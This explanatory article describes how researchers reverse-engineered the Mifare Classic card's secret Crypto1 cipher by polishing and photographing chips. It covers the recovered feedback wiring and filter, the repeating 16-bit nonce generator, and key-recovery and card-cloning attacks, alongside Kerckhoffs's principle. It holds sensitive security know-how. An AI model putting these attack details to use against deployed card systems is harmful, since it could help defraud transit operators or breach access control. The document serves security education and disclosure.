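# Recovering Secret Ciphers by Imaging Chips, from Mifare Classic Onward

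## Secret ciphers and the chips that carry them

A cipher is a procedure that scrambles a message under the control of a key, so that only someone who holds the key can unscramble it. Many of the ciphers in daily use are public, but some makers of access cards, transit tickets, cordless phones and car keys built their own secret ciphers into chips. Millions of customers therefore received a cipher along with the product, in a form that the makers expected no ordinary attacker to be able to read. In 2007 and 2008, researchers photographed the chip in one very common card, the Mifare Classic, and worked out its secret cipher, Crypto1.

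### Cards, car keys and their challenges

A contactless card is a piece of plastic containing a small chip and an antenna. It has no battery, so the chip draws power from the radio field of a reader, the terminal at a ticket gate or an office door. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) describe such a card as a small memory that a reader can access wirelessly, with enough computing ability for simple cryptography. They cite figures from the manufacturer, NXP, of more than 1 billion Mifare cards sold and about 200 million of the Classic type in use. The memory may hold a passenger's travel credit or an employee's access rights. The cipher is meant to stop strangers from reading or copying the memory, and cardholders from adding credit without paying.

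Car keys use the same idea. Verdult and Garcia (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, list three parts: a tiny radio chip, called the transponder, in the plastic of the key; an antenna coil in the dashboard, usually around the ignition barrel; and an immobiliser unit that prevents the engine from starting unless the right transponder is present. The transponder is separate from the battery-powered remote that unlocks the doors. European rules have required an immobiliser in every new car since 1995, so a great many people carry these chips too.

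Cards and readers identify themselves by challenge and response, because anyone with a radio receiver could record a password and send it again later. The card and the reader hold the same secret key, which neither ever transmits. The card sends a nonce, a number meant to be used once. The reader feeds the nonce and the key into the cipher and sends back the result with a nonce of its own. The card does the same calculation, and if the results match, the reader must hold the key. The card then answers the reader's nonce in the same way. Each answer is valid only for its own nonce, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse a recorded exchange as long as the nonces do not repeat. In a car, the immobiliser unit proves itself first and the transponder then replies.

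The card and the reader must run the same cipher. Every card and reader in the system therefore contains the secret cipher, and an attacker can buy one to study.

### Stream ciphers and the four-bit register

Most of the ciphers in these products are stream ciphers, which expand a short key into a long sequence of bits, the keystream, and combine it with the message bit by bit using XOR. XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the message is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the encrypted message is 1101. Applying XOR with 0110 again turns 1101 back into 1011, so the receiver only needs to produce the same keystream to decrypt the message.

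The usual source of keystream in cheap hardware is a linear feedback shift register, or LFSR: a row of one-bit cells that shifts by one place at each step and refills the empty cell with the XOR of certain chosen cells. Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996), in *Stream Ciphers*, work through one with four cells. At each step the rightmost bit leaves as output, the other three move one place to the right, and the new leftmost bit is the XOR of the old leftmost and old rightmost bits. Starting from 0110, the register runs like this:

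| Step | State | Output bit | New leftmost bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0110 | 0 | 0 XOR 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0011 | 1 | 0 XOR 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 1001 | 1 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 0100 | 0 | 0 XOR 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0010 | 0 | 0 XOR 0 = 0 |
| 5 | 0001 | 1 | 0 XOR 1 = 1 |
| 6 | 1000 | 0 | 1 XOR 0 = 1 |
| 7 | 1100 | 0 | 1 XOR 0 = 1 |

After fifteen steps the register returns to 0110, having passed through every four-bit state except 0000, which would produce only zeros. This is the longest possible cycle for four cells. With well-chosen feedback, a register of *L* cells runs for 2^*L* − 1 steps before it repeats, or about 281 trillion steps for 48 cells. The output also passes several statistical tests for randomness, and the circuit is very cheap to build.

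It is still useless as a cipher on its own. Suppose an attacker has the eight output bits in the table, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and knows that the register has four cells but not which ones feed back. Each new bit is the XOR of some selection of the four bits before it. Write *c*₁ for whether the most recent bit belongs to the selection (1 if so, 0 if not), *c*₂ for the bit before that, and so on to *c*₄. The fifth to eighth output bits then give four equations, with addition meaning XOR:

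- *c*₂ + *c*₃ = 0
- *c*₃ + *c*₄ = 1
- *c*₁ + *c*₄ = 0
- *c*₂ = 0

So *c*₂ and *c*₃ are 0, *c*₄ and *c*₁ are 1, and the attacker knows the whole wiring and can compute every later bit. For a register of *L* cells, 2*L* bits of output are enough, or 96 bits for 48 cells, and a fast algorithm can find the wiring from them. The attacker gets those bits whenever part of a message is predictable, because XORing that part with its encrypted form gives the keystream.

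The attack works because XOR is linear, which keeps the equations simple. Designers therefore put a filter function, a small circuit that combines selected cells non-linearly, between the register and the keystream. In the four-cell register, the filter could output the rightmost bit XORed with the AND of the two middle bits (AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1). From the state 0110, this filter outputs 1, whereas the plain register output 0. The equations now contain products of unknown bits, so the easy method of solving them fails. Crypto1 follows this general plan, with 48 cells and a filter that reads 20 of them.

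How much harder the filter makes an attack depends on its design. Menezes and colleagues note that generators of this kind have no mathematical proof of security and can be trusted only after they have survived enough public scrutiny. They add that most stream ciphers in practical use were confidential, which made the ciphers people relied on less likely to get that scrutiny.

### What a photograph of a chip shows

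A chip is a stack of thin layers. In the Mifare Classic, transistors are at the bottom, followed by a layer that forms the logic gates, three layers of metal wiring, and a cover on top (Nohl, 2008, *Hardware Security*). A transistor is an electrical switch. A logic gate is a handful of transistors that computes something simple, such as AND or XOR. A flip-flop, a related kind of cell, stores one bit. The metal wiring connects the gates, with short vertical links between layers.

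To save work, designers rarely draw each gate afresh. They pick ready-made layouts, called standard cells, from a library and place copies across the chip's surface. Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, counted several thousand gates on the Mifare Classic chip but only about 70 types, so someone reverse-engineering the chip can identify thousands of gates by learning to recognize about 70 shapes. Delayering, or removing the layers one at a time and photographing each, then exposes the wires. The gates and the wires between them make up the netlist, a complete description of the circuit. An LFSR is fairly easy to spot in a netlist because it is a long chain of flip-flops, with XOR gates leading from some of them back to the start.

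The Mifare Classic stores its secret key in EEPROM, a rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. Each EEPROM cell holds its bit as a small electric charge trapped inside a transistor, and the cell has the same shape with or without the charge. Pictures from an ordinary microscope therefore show where the memory is and how the cipher reads from it, but not what it contains. Nohl and colleagues faced this limit, since even full knowledge of the hardware would not have told them what data the memory cells held. Some chips, however, have fixed data built into the pattern of the silicon or metal, and those bits can be visible.

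Some chips carry a mesh of fine wires over the circuit to detect tampering, and a chip could in principle destroy its own data when someone opens it. Starbug and Nohl, in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, accept that such measures may protect keys but argue that they do nothing to protect algorithms. This is mostly because an attacker who wants the algorithm can ruin a dozen cards and buy a dozen more, whereas the key in a particular card is lost if that card's memory is erased. The wiring that implements the algorithm also remains in the chip after it stops working.

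A stored key is still not safe, though extracting it takes different methods from photographing gates. Starbug and Nohl also hold that everything a self-contained chip needs, including data, is somewhere on the chip, and they rate the effort of extracting master keys from the security modules in many card readers as low.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case against relying on a secret design is much older than the chip. In January 1883, August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements in *La cryptographie militaire* for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second was that the system should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and take it to mean that a cipher must stay secure when everything about it except the key is known.

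Kerckhoffs based his argument on how many people have to share the secret. A few individuals exchanging letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious method. Army commanders cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and if many officers carry the system, any engagement that one of them takes part in may compromise it. Kerckhoffs stated explicitly that the secret meant the tables, dictionaries and machines, not the key. He wanted the army to replace its code dictionary with a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. A transit card is a harder case than any he considered, because an opponent can get the machine at the transit company's counter instead of having to capture it.

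The third requirement was that the correspondents could change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people too often forget this half of the advice. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws a general rule from the two requirements together: every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. A secret design, meaning an algorithm or circuit that the maker keeps unpublished, fits this rule poorly. It is the same in every unit sold, so one disclosure exposes them all, and replacing it means replacing the chips. A secret key is a number that can differ from card to card and that the operator can change. But if every card in a city shares one key, anyone who extracts it from one card has it for all of them, which makes the key nearly as fragile as a secret design.

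A company can keep its cipher secret and still satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the system stays secure once the cipher gets out. Secrecy can also be useful while it lasts. By the count of Nohl and colleagues, Crypto1 went undisclosed for 14 years, which is a long time for a cheap product. But Verdult and Garcia observe that once the inner workings of a car-key cipher are known, the first published attack often follows within weeks. Secrecy had kept away the people who would have found the faults early, when they were still cheap to repair.

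This matters for governance hardware as well as for fares and cars. Governance hardware is a chip or chip feature meant to enforce or verify a rule against the wishes of whoever holds the device. Proposed controls on AI chips are one example, and their designers would have to decide which parts of the mechanism the owner could safely know.

### How a secret algorithm gets out

Photographing gates is one of several routes by which an unpublished algorithm can become public:

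- Leak: somebody with access to the specification passes it on or posts it, often anonymously.
- Patent: an inventor who wants legal protection has to describe the invention in a public document, which may give away part of the cipher.
- Black-box analysis: an outsider infers the design from the system's inputs and outputs without opening anything, as British codebreakers did in the Second World War with the German Lorenz cipher, which they broke without ever acquiring one of the machines.
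- Software disassembly: if the cipher also exists in a computer program, an analyst can translate the program back into readable instructions, as Verdult and Garcia did with a locksmith's software package.
- Reading a chip's stored code: where a small processor runs the cipher as a program, an attacker who copies the program out of the chip's memory has the algorithm.
- Imaging the gates: where the cipher exists only as a circuit, an analyst can delayer the chip, photograph it and rebuild the netlist.

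How a secret cipher became public is not always clear. Nohl and colleagues list Hitag2, a car-key cipher, among those recovered by disassembling software, while Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, say only that someone published it anonymously. Both may be right, since someone could have disassembled the software and then published the result anonymously.

A maker that wants to keep a cipher secret can close off most of these routes with enough care. It can guard its documents, file no patent and release no software. Black-box analysis usually needs a rough idea of the cipher's structure to start from, and Nohl and colleagues note that it works only on ciphers whose output has statistical flaws, so a sound cipher resists it. Imaging needs a copy of the chip, but the maker cannot withhold that from its customers.

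## Mifare Classic: reading the Crypto1 cipher from a chip

The Mifare Classic went on sale in 1994, and for nearly 14 years nobody published how its cipher worked. Nohl and Plötz (2008) first did so in *Little Security, Despite Obscurity*, a talk given on 28 December 2007 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference in Berlin. The recording came out about two weeks later. Karsten Nohl was a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, and Henryk Plötz was studying computer science at Humboldt University in Berlin. They had worked with Starbug, the pseudonym of Jan Krissler of the Chaos Computer Club, a Berlin hacker group. Nohl's supervisor, David Evans, co-wrote the paper that followed with the three of them.

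The researchers started from the chip because they had no software to disassemble, which would have been easier. As far as any outsider knew, Crypto1 existed only as circuitry, in the cards and in the chips inside the readers. In *Mifare Classic*, a diploma thesis on the project, Plötz (2008) adds that no independent expert had ever reviewed the cipher, although several other chipmakers, including Infineon and Hitachi, held licences for the technology.

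The team published the cipher in stages. Nohl, Starbug and Plötz (2007) showed slides in Berlin that outlined it (a 48-bit register, a filter and a 16-bit random number generator) but left out the exact wiring. Two days later Weinmann (2007), in *Philips/NXP/Mifare CRYPTO1 mostly reverse-engineered*, told a cryptography mailing list that the team had recovered most of it. In February, University of Virginia (2008) reported that the team was holding back details so that criminals could not use them. Nohl's *Cryptanalysis of Crypto-1* gave the first details of the filter in March 2008, and the full method and the feedback wiring appeared later that year in the paper for the USENIX Security Symposium. The online version of Plötz's thesis contains the complete cipher as computer code.

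### Sanding down a square millimetre

The chip has an area of about one square millimetre. Memory takes up a quarter of it, and the radio circuits and outside connections take up another quarter. The remaining half is digital logic, which includes the cipher.

Nohl and colleagues first freed the chips from their plastic cards by leaving the cards in acetone, which dissolved the plastic in about half an hour. Fuming nitric acid also works but is more dangerous to handle. Nohl (2008) told the Black Hat security conference that an attacker can skip this step by buying blank chips that have never been in a card.

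The team then removed the chip's layers by polishing it with a fine emulsion or with sandpaper graded at 0.04 micrometres. Either takes off a layer about a micrometre thick within minutes, and they found polishing easier to control than chemical etching. A machine can do the polishing, or a patient person can do it by hand with sandpaper. Nohl's slides quote Starbug as saying it works on a kitchen table.

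The main difficulty was keeping the chip level during polishing. If a layer is one micrometre thick and the chip is one millimetre across, a tilt of less than 0.06 degrees is enough to expose different layers on opposite sides of the chip. The team embedded each chip in a block of plastic, which made it easier to hold level, and accepted that some tilt would remain. They then polished a little further and photographed the chip again to capture the missing part of each layer, and adapted their software to join parts from different sets of pictures.

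They photographed the chip through an ordinary optical microscope at 500 times magnification. The whole chip did not fit in one frame, so according to Plötz each polishing step needed about 20 pictures. He reports that the team ground down about a dozen chips before they had every relevant detail, because some polishing went wrong and some photographs were poor. Replacement chips cost about half a euro each.

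The team joined the pictures with hugin, a free program for making panoramas. Such software is normally used for pictures taken by a photographer turning on the spot, but a microscope always points straight down. The team therefore limited the variation in viewing angle to a tiny value, such as 0.1 degrees. They also marked a few matching points in each picture by hand. This produced one large image for each of the chip's six layers.

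Nohl said the microscope and its one-megapixel camera cost less than $1,000 and were of a kind found in most laboratories. The University of Virginia put the total cost of equipment at about $1,000, compared with the $100,000 to $500,000 that commercial firms charged to analyse a chip, for example in a patent dispute. But the commercial prices include wages, and the team's figure leaves out a great deal of unpaid skilled work.

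### Finding every copy of a gate

According to Plötz, the chip has around 10,000 logic gates, all from the library of about 70 types. A person marked one example of each type on the image of the logic layer, and a program then found the rest by template matching. It slid each example, called a template, over the image and measured how well the two matched at every position.

The measure was normalized cross-correlation. Lewis, in *Fast Normalized Cross-Correlation*, the reference that Nohl and colleagues cite for it, had used it to follow objects from frame to frame in the film *Forrest Gump*. With the template at position (*u*, *v*), the score is:

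γ(*u*, *v*) = Σ [*f*(*x*, *y*) − *f̄*] · [*t*(*x* − *u*, *y* − *v*) − *t̄*] ÷ √( Σ [*f*(*x*, *y*) − *f̄*]² · Σ [*t*(*x* − *u*, *y* − *v*) − *t̄*]² )

Here *f*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of the image at one pixel, and *t* is the brightness of the template pixel lying over it. *f̄* is the average brightness of the image under the template, *t̄* is the average brightness of the template, and each sum runs over the pixels the template covers. The numerator multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel after subtracting their averages, so it is large when both are brighter than average in the same places and darker in the same places. The denominator divides out the contrast of each picture, so the score always lies between −1 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

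To see why the averages and the division matter, suppose the template has four pixels with brightness values 10, 20, 20 and 10, so it is dark at the ends and light in the middle.

| Part of the image | Pixels | Plain sum of products | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gate, in a brighter photograph | 50, 70, 70, 50 | 3,800 | 1 |
| Different gate, brighter still | 90, 90, 80, 80 | 5,100 | 0 |

Polishing had left the team's photographs uneven in colour and brightness, so they needed a measure that ignored such differences. The normalized score picks the right gate, whereas simply multiplying the pixels and adding up the products would pick the wrong one because it is brighter.

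Lewis notes that the score does not allow for changes of scale or rotation. Scale did not matter because every photograph had the same magnification, but chip designers often rotate or mirror a standard cell to make it fit, so the program also searched for rotated and mirrored versions of each template. It looked for the largest gates first because some large gates contain the layout of a smaller one, which the program could otherwise have reported instead. Searching the whole chip took less than ten minutes.

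The team still had to work out what each type of gate computed, which they did by hand, once per type. They considered using a circuit simulator but decided it was not worth the trouble for 70 types.

### Finding the cipher and tracing its wires

The program's map of the chip labelled every gate but showed no wires. Tracing all the wires would have been possible but very slow. The cipher made up less than a tenth of the gates, so the team looked for it first.

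The team already knew roughly what to look for. The manufacturer had published the key length, 48 bits, so the chain of flip-flops would be at least 48 cells long. The XOR gates around it would also stand out, because ordinary control logic contains few of them. Plötz adds that a cipher tends to be densely wired, with few connections to the rest of the chip. They found a matching circuit in one corner of the chip. A smaller circuit beside it had an output but no input, which suggested it was the random number generator.

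For these two circuits, Nohl and colleagues traced the wires by eye through the three metal layers, about 1,500 connections in all. They call this step error-prone and say they caught all their mistakes through repeated checking and statistical tests. One test relied on the principle that a well-designed part of a filter function should output 1 for exactly half of its possible inputs, since otherwise its output would reveal too much about them. An XOR gate outputs 1 for two of its four input combinations, but an AND gate does so for only one, so mistaking one for the other would probably change the proportion of 1s.

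The finished filter passes this test. In Plötz's code, it consists of two kinds of four-input function, each of which gives 1 for 8 of its 16 possible inputs, and a five-input function that gives 1 for 16 of 32. But the test cannot detect swapped wires leading into the same function, because the swap doesn't change the number of 1s. Such a mistake shows up only when the reconstructed cipher disagrees with a real card.

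The team later wrote scripts that correctly detected over 95 per cent of the metal connections, although they called this result preliminary. Automated netlist extraction has since become a separate research field.

### What the photographs left out

Nohl and colleagues did not trace the chip's control logic, the circuits that determine what enters the cipher and when. They therefore knew how the register and the filter worked, but not the exact timing or the order in which the key and the card's identification number (ID) went in. According to Plötz, the cipher circuit in the photographs also did not seem to have enough inputs to take in both the 48-bit key and the 32-bit ID at the start of an exchange. This raised the possibility that the cipher did not use the ID at all.

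Plötz showed by experiment, without looking inside the chip, that Crypto1 uses the card's ID. He used OpenPCD, a card reader with a published design that contains one of NXP's own reader chips. That chip runs Crypto1 internally, but the reader's software supplies the key and card ID. Plötz changed the software so that it could supply false values. When he gave the chip the right key and a wrong ID, authentication between the card and the reader failed.

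He then looked for pairs of errors that cancelled out. The key and the ID have 80 bits between them, and the register holds only 48, so about 4 billion different combinations must lead to each starting state. If Plötz altered the key and then found a change to the ID that made the exchange succeed again, he had found two combinations with the same starting state. His first guess was that the cipher simply XORed each key bit with the ID bit of the same number. For bits 0 to 4 the guess worked, since flipping the same bit in both kept the exchange valid. At bit 5 it failed. He had to flip bits 0 and 5 of the ID to make up for flipping bit 5 of the key, and from there the pattern grew:

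| Key bit flipped | ID bits that cancel it | Feedback cells it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| 9 | 0, 4, 9 | 9, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 0, 1, 5, 10 | 10, 9, 5, 0 |
| 12 | 0, 2, 3, 7, 12 | 12, 10, 9, 5, 0 |

The pattern results from the cipher's start-up procedure. The register begins with the key in its 48 cells, numbered here so that cell 0 holds the next bit to leave and cell 47 the newest. Over the next 32 steps the ID enters one bit at a time, each bit XORed into the new bit that the feedback produces. The card's nonce enters in the same way, but it is the same for both sides, so it does not affect the comparison. A flipped key bit moves down the register by one cell per step. Whenever it reaches a cell that feeds back, it flips the new bit unless the ID bit arriving at that step is flipped too. Key bit 5 starts in cell 5, which feeds back, so ID bit 0 has to change.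 Five steps later the key bit reaches cell 0, which also feeds back, so ID bit 5 has to change.

The list of cancelling bits therefore shows which cells feed back. Plötz could test only key bits 0 to 31, because the ID is 32 bits long, and he located 13 of the register's 18 feedback cells. They match the wiring in the photographs. Because the experiment did not depend on the images, this match is good evidence that the team had read them correctly. It also shows that this part of the cipher could have been found without the photographs. The team got the filter from the images, but researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands soon recovered the whole cipher without opening a chip.

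### How Crypto1 works

Crypto1's register refills from 18 of its 48 cells, called taps: cells 0, 5, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 24, 25, 27, 29, 35, 39, 41, 42 and 43. Cryptographers write such a list as a polynomial, in which every term after the first stands for one tap or for the new bit. Nohl and colleagues give it as:

*x*⁴⁸ + *x*⁴³ + *x*³⁹ + *x*³⁸ + *x*³⁶ + *x*³⁴ + *x*³³ + *x*³¹ + *x*²⁹ + *x*²⁴ + *x*²³ + *x*²¹ + *x*¹⁹ + *x*¹³ + *x*⁹ + *x*⁷ + *x*⁶ + *x*⁵ + 1

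Subtracting each exponent from 48 gives the cell number, so *x*⁴⁸ is cell 0 and *x*⁴³ is cell 5. The final 1 stands for the new bit.

This register has the longest possible cycle, 2^48 − 1 steps, which would take 84 years at the card's speed of about 106,000 steps per second. The team confirmed the length using algebra that let them jump ahead by any number of steps. They found that the register returns to its starting state after 2^48 − 1 steps but not after any smaller number that divides 2^48 − 1, which rules out a shorter cycle. This result is also a check on the wiring. If the team had missed one tap or counted one too many, the number of taps would have been odd, and a register full of 1s would have stayed that way, making the longest cycle impossible.

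The filter reads the 20 odd-numbered cells from 9 to 47 and splits them into five groups of four. Each group goes into one of two small functions, and a last function combines the five resulting bits into one bit of keystream. Each small function outputs 0 and 1 equally often across all possible inputs, but not when some inputs are fixed. In one of them, if a certain input stays at 0, the output is 0 in five of the eight possible cases. Nohl used biases of this kind to recover some of the key bits.

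The Crypto1 circuit is tiny, at about 400 gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the area of a NAND, the simplest two-input gate. The smallest known circuit for AES, the public standard cipher, took up 3,400 and had been designed for chips like the Mifare Classic. Crypto1 is also faster, producing one bit of keystream per clock cycle, whereas the small AES circuit needed about 1,000 cycles per 128-bit block.

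The drawback of this economical design is that the feedback is purely linear. Once the register has its starting state, nothing non-linear enters it, so anyone who learns its state at one moment can calculate it for any earlier or later moment. Nohl and colleagues considered this a serious weakness by the standards of 2008.

### Random numbers that repeat every 0.6 seconds

The second circuit in the corner, which generates the card's nonce, turned out to be weaker than the cipher. Plötz had suspected a problem before the photographs showed its cause. When he recorded 27 exchanges, switching the reader off and on by hand each time, the card sent the same nonce in 12 of them. The nonce is 32 bits long, so a good generator would produce the same nonce twice in a row about once in 4 billion attempts.

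The generator is a linear feedback shift register with only 16 cells. It can therefore produce at most 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 different nonces, however long each one is. It advances once for every 128 cycles of the reader's radio signal, which has a frequency of 13.56 MHz:

- 13,560,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 106,000 steps per second
- 65,535 ÷ 106,000 ≈ 0.62 seconds

The sequence repeats every 0.62 seconds. Worse, the register resets to the same value every time the card powers up, so the nonce depends only on how long the card has been on. The card draws its power from the reader, and whoever controls the reader can control that time. With their own software on the OpenPCD, the team obtained the same "random" nonce in every exchange. They could also make the numbers from NXP's reader chip repeat.

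The reset is a strange mistake because it required extra circuitry. If the designers had left it out, the register would have kept whatever unpredictable value it held before. Nohl and colleagues also suggest using the cipher's own register as the random number generator. The space taken by the separate 16-bit circuit could then have been used to enlarge the cipher to 64 bits, making every key search 65,536 times longer on a chip of the same size. A reviewer with access to the design could have suggested this change in 1994. But Nohl and colleagues do not claim that these repairs would have made the card fit for high-security use, and they leave open whether a strong cipher can fit in fewer than 500 gates.

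### Trying all the keys

An attacker still needed a card's secret key to read or copy it, but knowing the cipher made the key much easier to find.

Until then, Plötz writes, the only publicly discussed attack was to try keys on the card itself. The card's timing limits this to one attempt every 6 milliseconds, so trying all 2^48 possible keys (about 281 trillion) would take some 53,500 years. An attacker who knows the cipher needs a card and a genuine reader only long enough to record two exchanges between them. The attacker can then use any hardware to search for the key that reproduces both, without the card's limit on speed.

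Nohl and colleagues measured how long this takes on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rearrange. Crypto1 is so simple that six copies of it fit on one FPGA, and they had an array of 64:

- 64 × 6 = 384 copies of the cipher
- 281 trillion keys ÷ 384 ≈ 733 billion keys for each copy
- 733 billion ÷ 3,000 seconds (50 minutes) ≈ 244 million keys per second for each copy

Each copy works like an assembly line and finishes one key per clock cycle, so testing 244 million keys per second requires a 244 MHz clock, an ordinary speed for such a chip. The array tried every key in just under 50 minutes, so it would find the right one in about 25 minutes on average. Nohl priced the array at $100,000. One of its FPGAs would need a little over two days to try every key, which fits the team's claim in December 2007 that a $100 device could find a key in about a week.

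Even without knowing the secret design, people could see that a 48-bit key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine that searched through 56-bit keys, of which there are 256 times as many. Since then, the cards had been secure mainly because outsiders could not build such a machine for a cipher they did not know.

Nohl and colleagues also found a way to avoid repeating the search for every card. Plötz's experiment had shown that for any key and card ID, every other ID has a matching key that leads to the same starting state. A table calculated for one ID therefore works for all of them if the attacker can also force the nonces to repeat, which the weak generator allows. A full table of 2^48 keys would fill about 1,500 terabytes. Rainbow tables, a standard technique, reduce this to a few terabytes by storing only the ends of long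 chains of calculations and recomputing the rest when needed. Nohl and colleagues estimated that an attacker with such a table could pose as a card in front of a genuine reader, record two replies and find the key within minutes, which they thought might make even bus tickets worth attacking.

### Would protecting the chip have helped?

The team found no tamper-proofing on the chip and nothing meant to confuse them. Whether either measure would have stopped them matters to any maker that still hopes to keep a chip's design secret, and their paper treats the two differently.

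The researchers argue that tamper-proofing can protect keys but not the structure of a circuit. The dozen chips they ruined support this, because a chip that wiped its memory when opened would have looked the same under the microscope.

Obfuscation means making the circuit harder to read, for instance by varying the layouts of the standard cells or scattering related gates across the chip. Nohl and colleagues believed it would not make their method infeasible, but said they did not know how much effort and cost it could add. In a later talk, Nohl said that scrambled placement might defeat a human reader but not an automated tool, and that dummy cells would make the job harder but not impossible. In MIT Technology Review's *How Smart Is a Smart Card?* (2008), he still listed obscuring the circuit as one way to improve such cards, along with using stronger ciphers that other experts had reviewed.

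None of this had been tested, because the Mifare Classic had no obfuscation. The chip was also easy to reverse-engineer in several ways. Its features were large enough to see with an optical microscope, and its cipher was small, regular and located in a corner. The researchers concluded that anyone can recover any algorithm that a manufacturer gives customers in hardware, and that even large chips are potential targets. They had demonstrated this for chips like the Mifare Classic, using sandpaper and about $1,000 of equipment. For larger or deliberately obfuscated chips, it was a prediction based on how much of the work they expected software to take over.

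## Mifare Classic after disclosure: attacks, a court case and continued use

While Nohl's team held back the details of the filter, a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the same cipher from the radio traffic between cards and readers. The group was interested in the Mifare Classic because nearly everyone in the Netherlands was about to carry one in the OV-chipkaart, a new national public transport card. Garcia and Jacobs, one a researcher in the group and the other its leader, describe the work in *The Fall of a Tiny Star* (2016) and admit that they may not be the most detached judges. By their account, the group had the whole cipher on 3 March 2008 and used a cloned card to open a secured door at their own university four days later.

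### Recovering the filter without a microscope

The Berlin speakers had not revealed which cells the filter read or what it computed from them, so the team had to work that out. They built a device for about €40, called the Ghost, that could emulate a card and send a reader any ID and nonce. They used it with readers that contained NXP's own chip and that they could load with any key.

Garcia and colleagues found which cells the filter reads by watching a single encrypted bit. The first bit a reader encrypts is the first bit of its own nonce, XORed with the filter's current output. The reader produced the same nonce each time the team restarted it, so if the encrypted bit changed, the filter's output must have changed. The team could also choose the contents of all 48 cells, because many readers accepted a 48-bit nonce even though cards send only 32 bits. They set the register to a random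 state, recorded the bit, then changed one cell and recorded it again. If the bit changed, the filter read that cell. If it never changed over many random states, the filter probably did not read that cell. This gave them the 20 odd-numbered cells from 9 to 47.

To work out how the filter combined those cells, the team guessed that it had the same layout as Hitag2, an NXP car-key cipher whose description was already on the internet. In that layout, small balanced functions, each with four inputs, feed a final function. If the guess was right, running one group of four cells through its 16 combinations, with every other cell fixed, would give eight 0s and eight 1s, or 16 identical bits if the other cells happened to cancel that group's influence. One run gave 0000110111010011, which has eight of each. The guess was correct, and 32 further states were enough to reveal the final function.

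The Radboud team never opened a chip, but they had help from people who had. Their paper calls the Berlin talk a great stimulus, and the credit divides roughly like this:

| Part of the system | Nohl's team | Radboud team |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback cells | Read the wiring from photographs and confirmed much of it with Plötz's experiment on keys and IDs | Used this result |
| Card's nonces | Found the 16-bit generator and its reset at power-up | Had noticed the repeating nonces independently |
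| Start-up | Showed that key and ID mix linearly | Worked out how the two nonces enter the register |
| Filter | Recovered it from photographs but held it back in Berlin | Recovered it independently from radio traffic |
| Authentication exchange | Did not trace the control logic | Worked out the messages and how each side calculates them |

Of the details the Radboud team took from the work of Nohl's team, the feedback wiring is the hardest to put a date on. Nohl's team did not publish it until the summer of 2008, several months after the Radboud team had a working cipher. Garcia and colleagues note that the wiring also follows from the relation between key and ID that Nohl and Plötz had presented in Berlin, so the Radboud team presumably worked it out from that.

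Both teams also had fast attacks by mid-March. On 12 March The Register (2008) quoted Nohl as saying his team could break any particular card in a few minutes, often with an ordinary PC.

### Why the keys fell so quickly

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, publishing a cipher should not put its keys at risk. Trying every Crypto1 key had taken up to 50 minutes on a $100,000 array of chips. The Radboud team could find a key in less than a second on an ordinary computer with about 8 MB of memory, because several faults in the design made one another worse.

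*A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic* (de Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia, 2008) describes an attack that used the weak nonces to recover data from a card's memory. It did not require knowledge of the cipher, Crypto1, which nobody at Radboud yet understood. If the card repeats its nonce, an attacker can make the keystream repeat as well, so the keystream from one predictable message also decrypts another. The attack did not recover a key, so it could not open a door that relied on the card's authentication.

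The nonces also reveal keystream during authentication. The card sends its nonce unencrypted, and the reader replies by encrypting the value that the same 16-bit generator would produce 64 steps later. Anyone who hears the nonce can calculate that value and XOR it with the encrypted reply to obtain 32 bits of keystream. A fake card can collect these bits from a genuine reader, because the reader has to reply before the card has authenticated itself.

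Getting from the keystream to the state of the register should have been the hard part. But the filter reads only every second cell, and the register shifts by one place per step. Keystream bits at even steps therefore depend on one half of the cells and bits at odd steps on the other half, and an attacker can work on each half separately:

- The 20 cells that the filter reads have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible contents, of which half, 524,288, agree with the first keystream bit.
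- Two steps later, one unknown bit has entered this half. That doubles the number of candidates, and the next keystream bit rules out about half of them, so the list stays about the same length.
- The other half of the cells gives a second list of about the same size.

Trying every pair from the two lists would mean testing about 275 billion combinations, a thousand times fewer than the number of keys. Because the feedback is linear, the attacker can avoid even this by calculating each half's contribution to the feedback separately, sorting both lists by that contribution and keeping only the entries that match.

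An attacker who has the state and knows the card's ID and nonce can then recover the key by undoing the linear steps that mixed in those two values. The reader's nonce enters the register later and is sent encrypted, so the attacker must decrypt it while running the register backwards. This requires the filter's output at each step, when the leftmost cell is still unknown. The filter does not read that cell, so the attacker can calculate the output, decrypt the nonce bit and fill in the missing cell.

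The parity bits also leaked information. A parity bit is a check bit sent with each byte so that the receiver can detect errors. The Mifare Classic calculates it from the unencrypted byte, then encrypts it with the same keystream bit that encrypts the next bit of the message. XORing the two encrypted bits cancels the keystream, so an eavesdropper can learn whether the two original bits were equal. This reveals only one bit per byte, but it later allowed attacks on a card without a reader.

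### Attacks from 2008 to 2024

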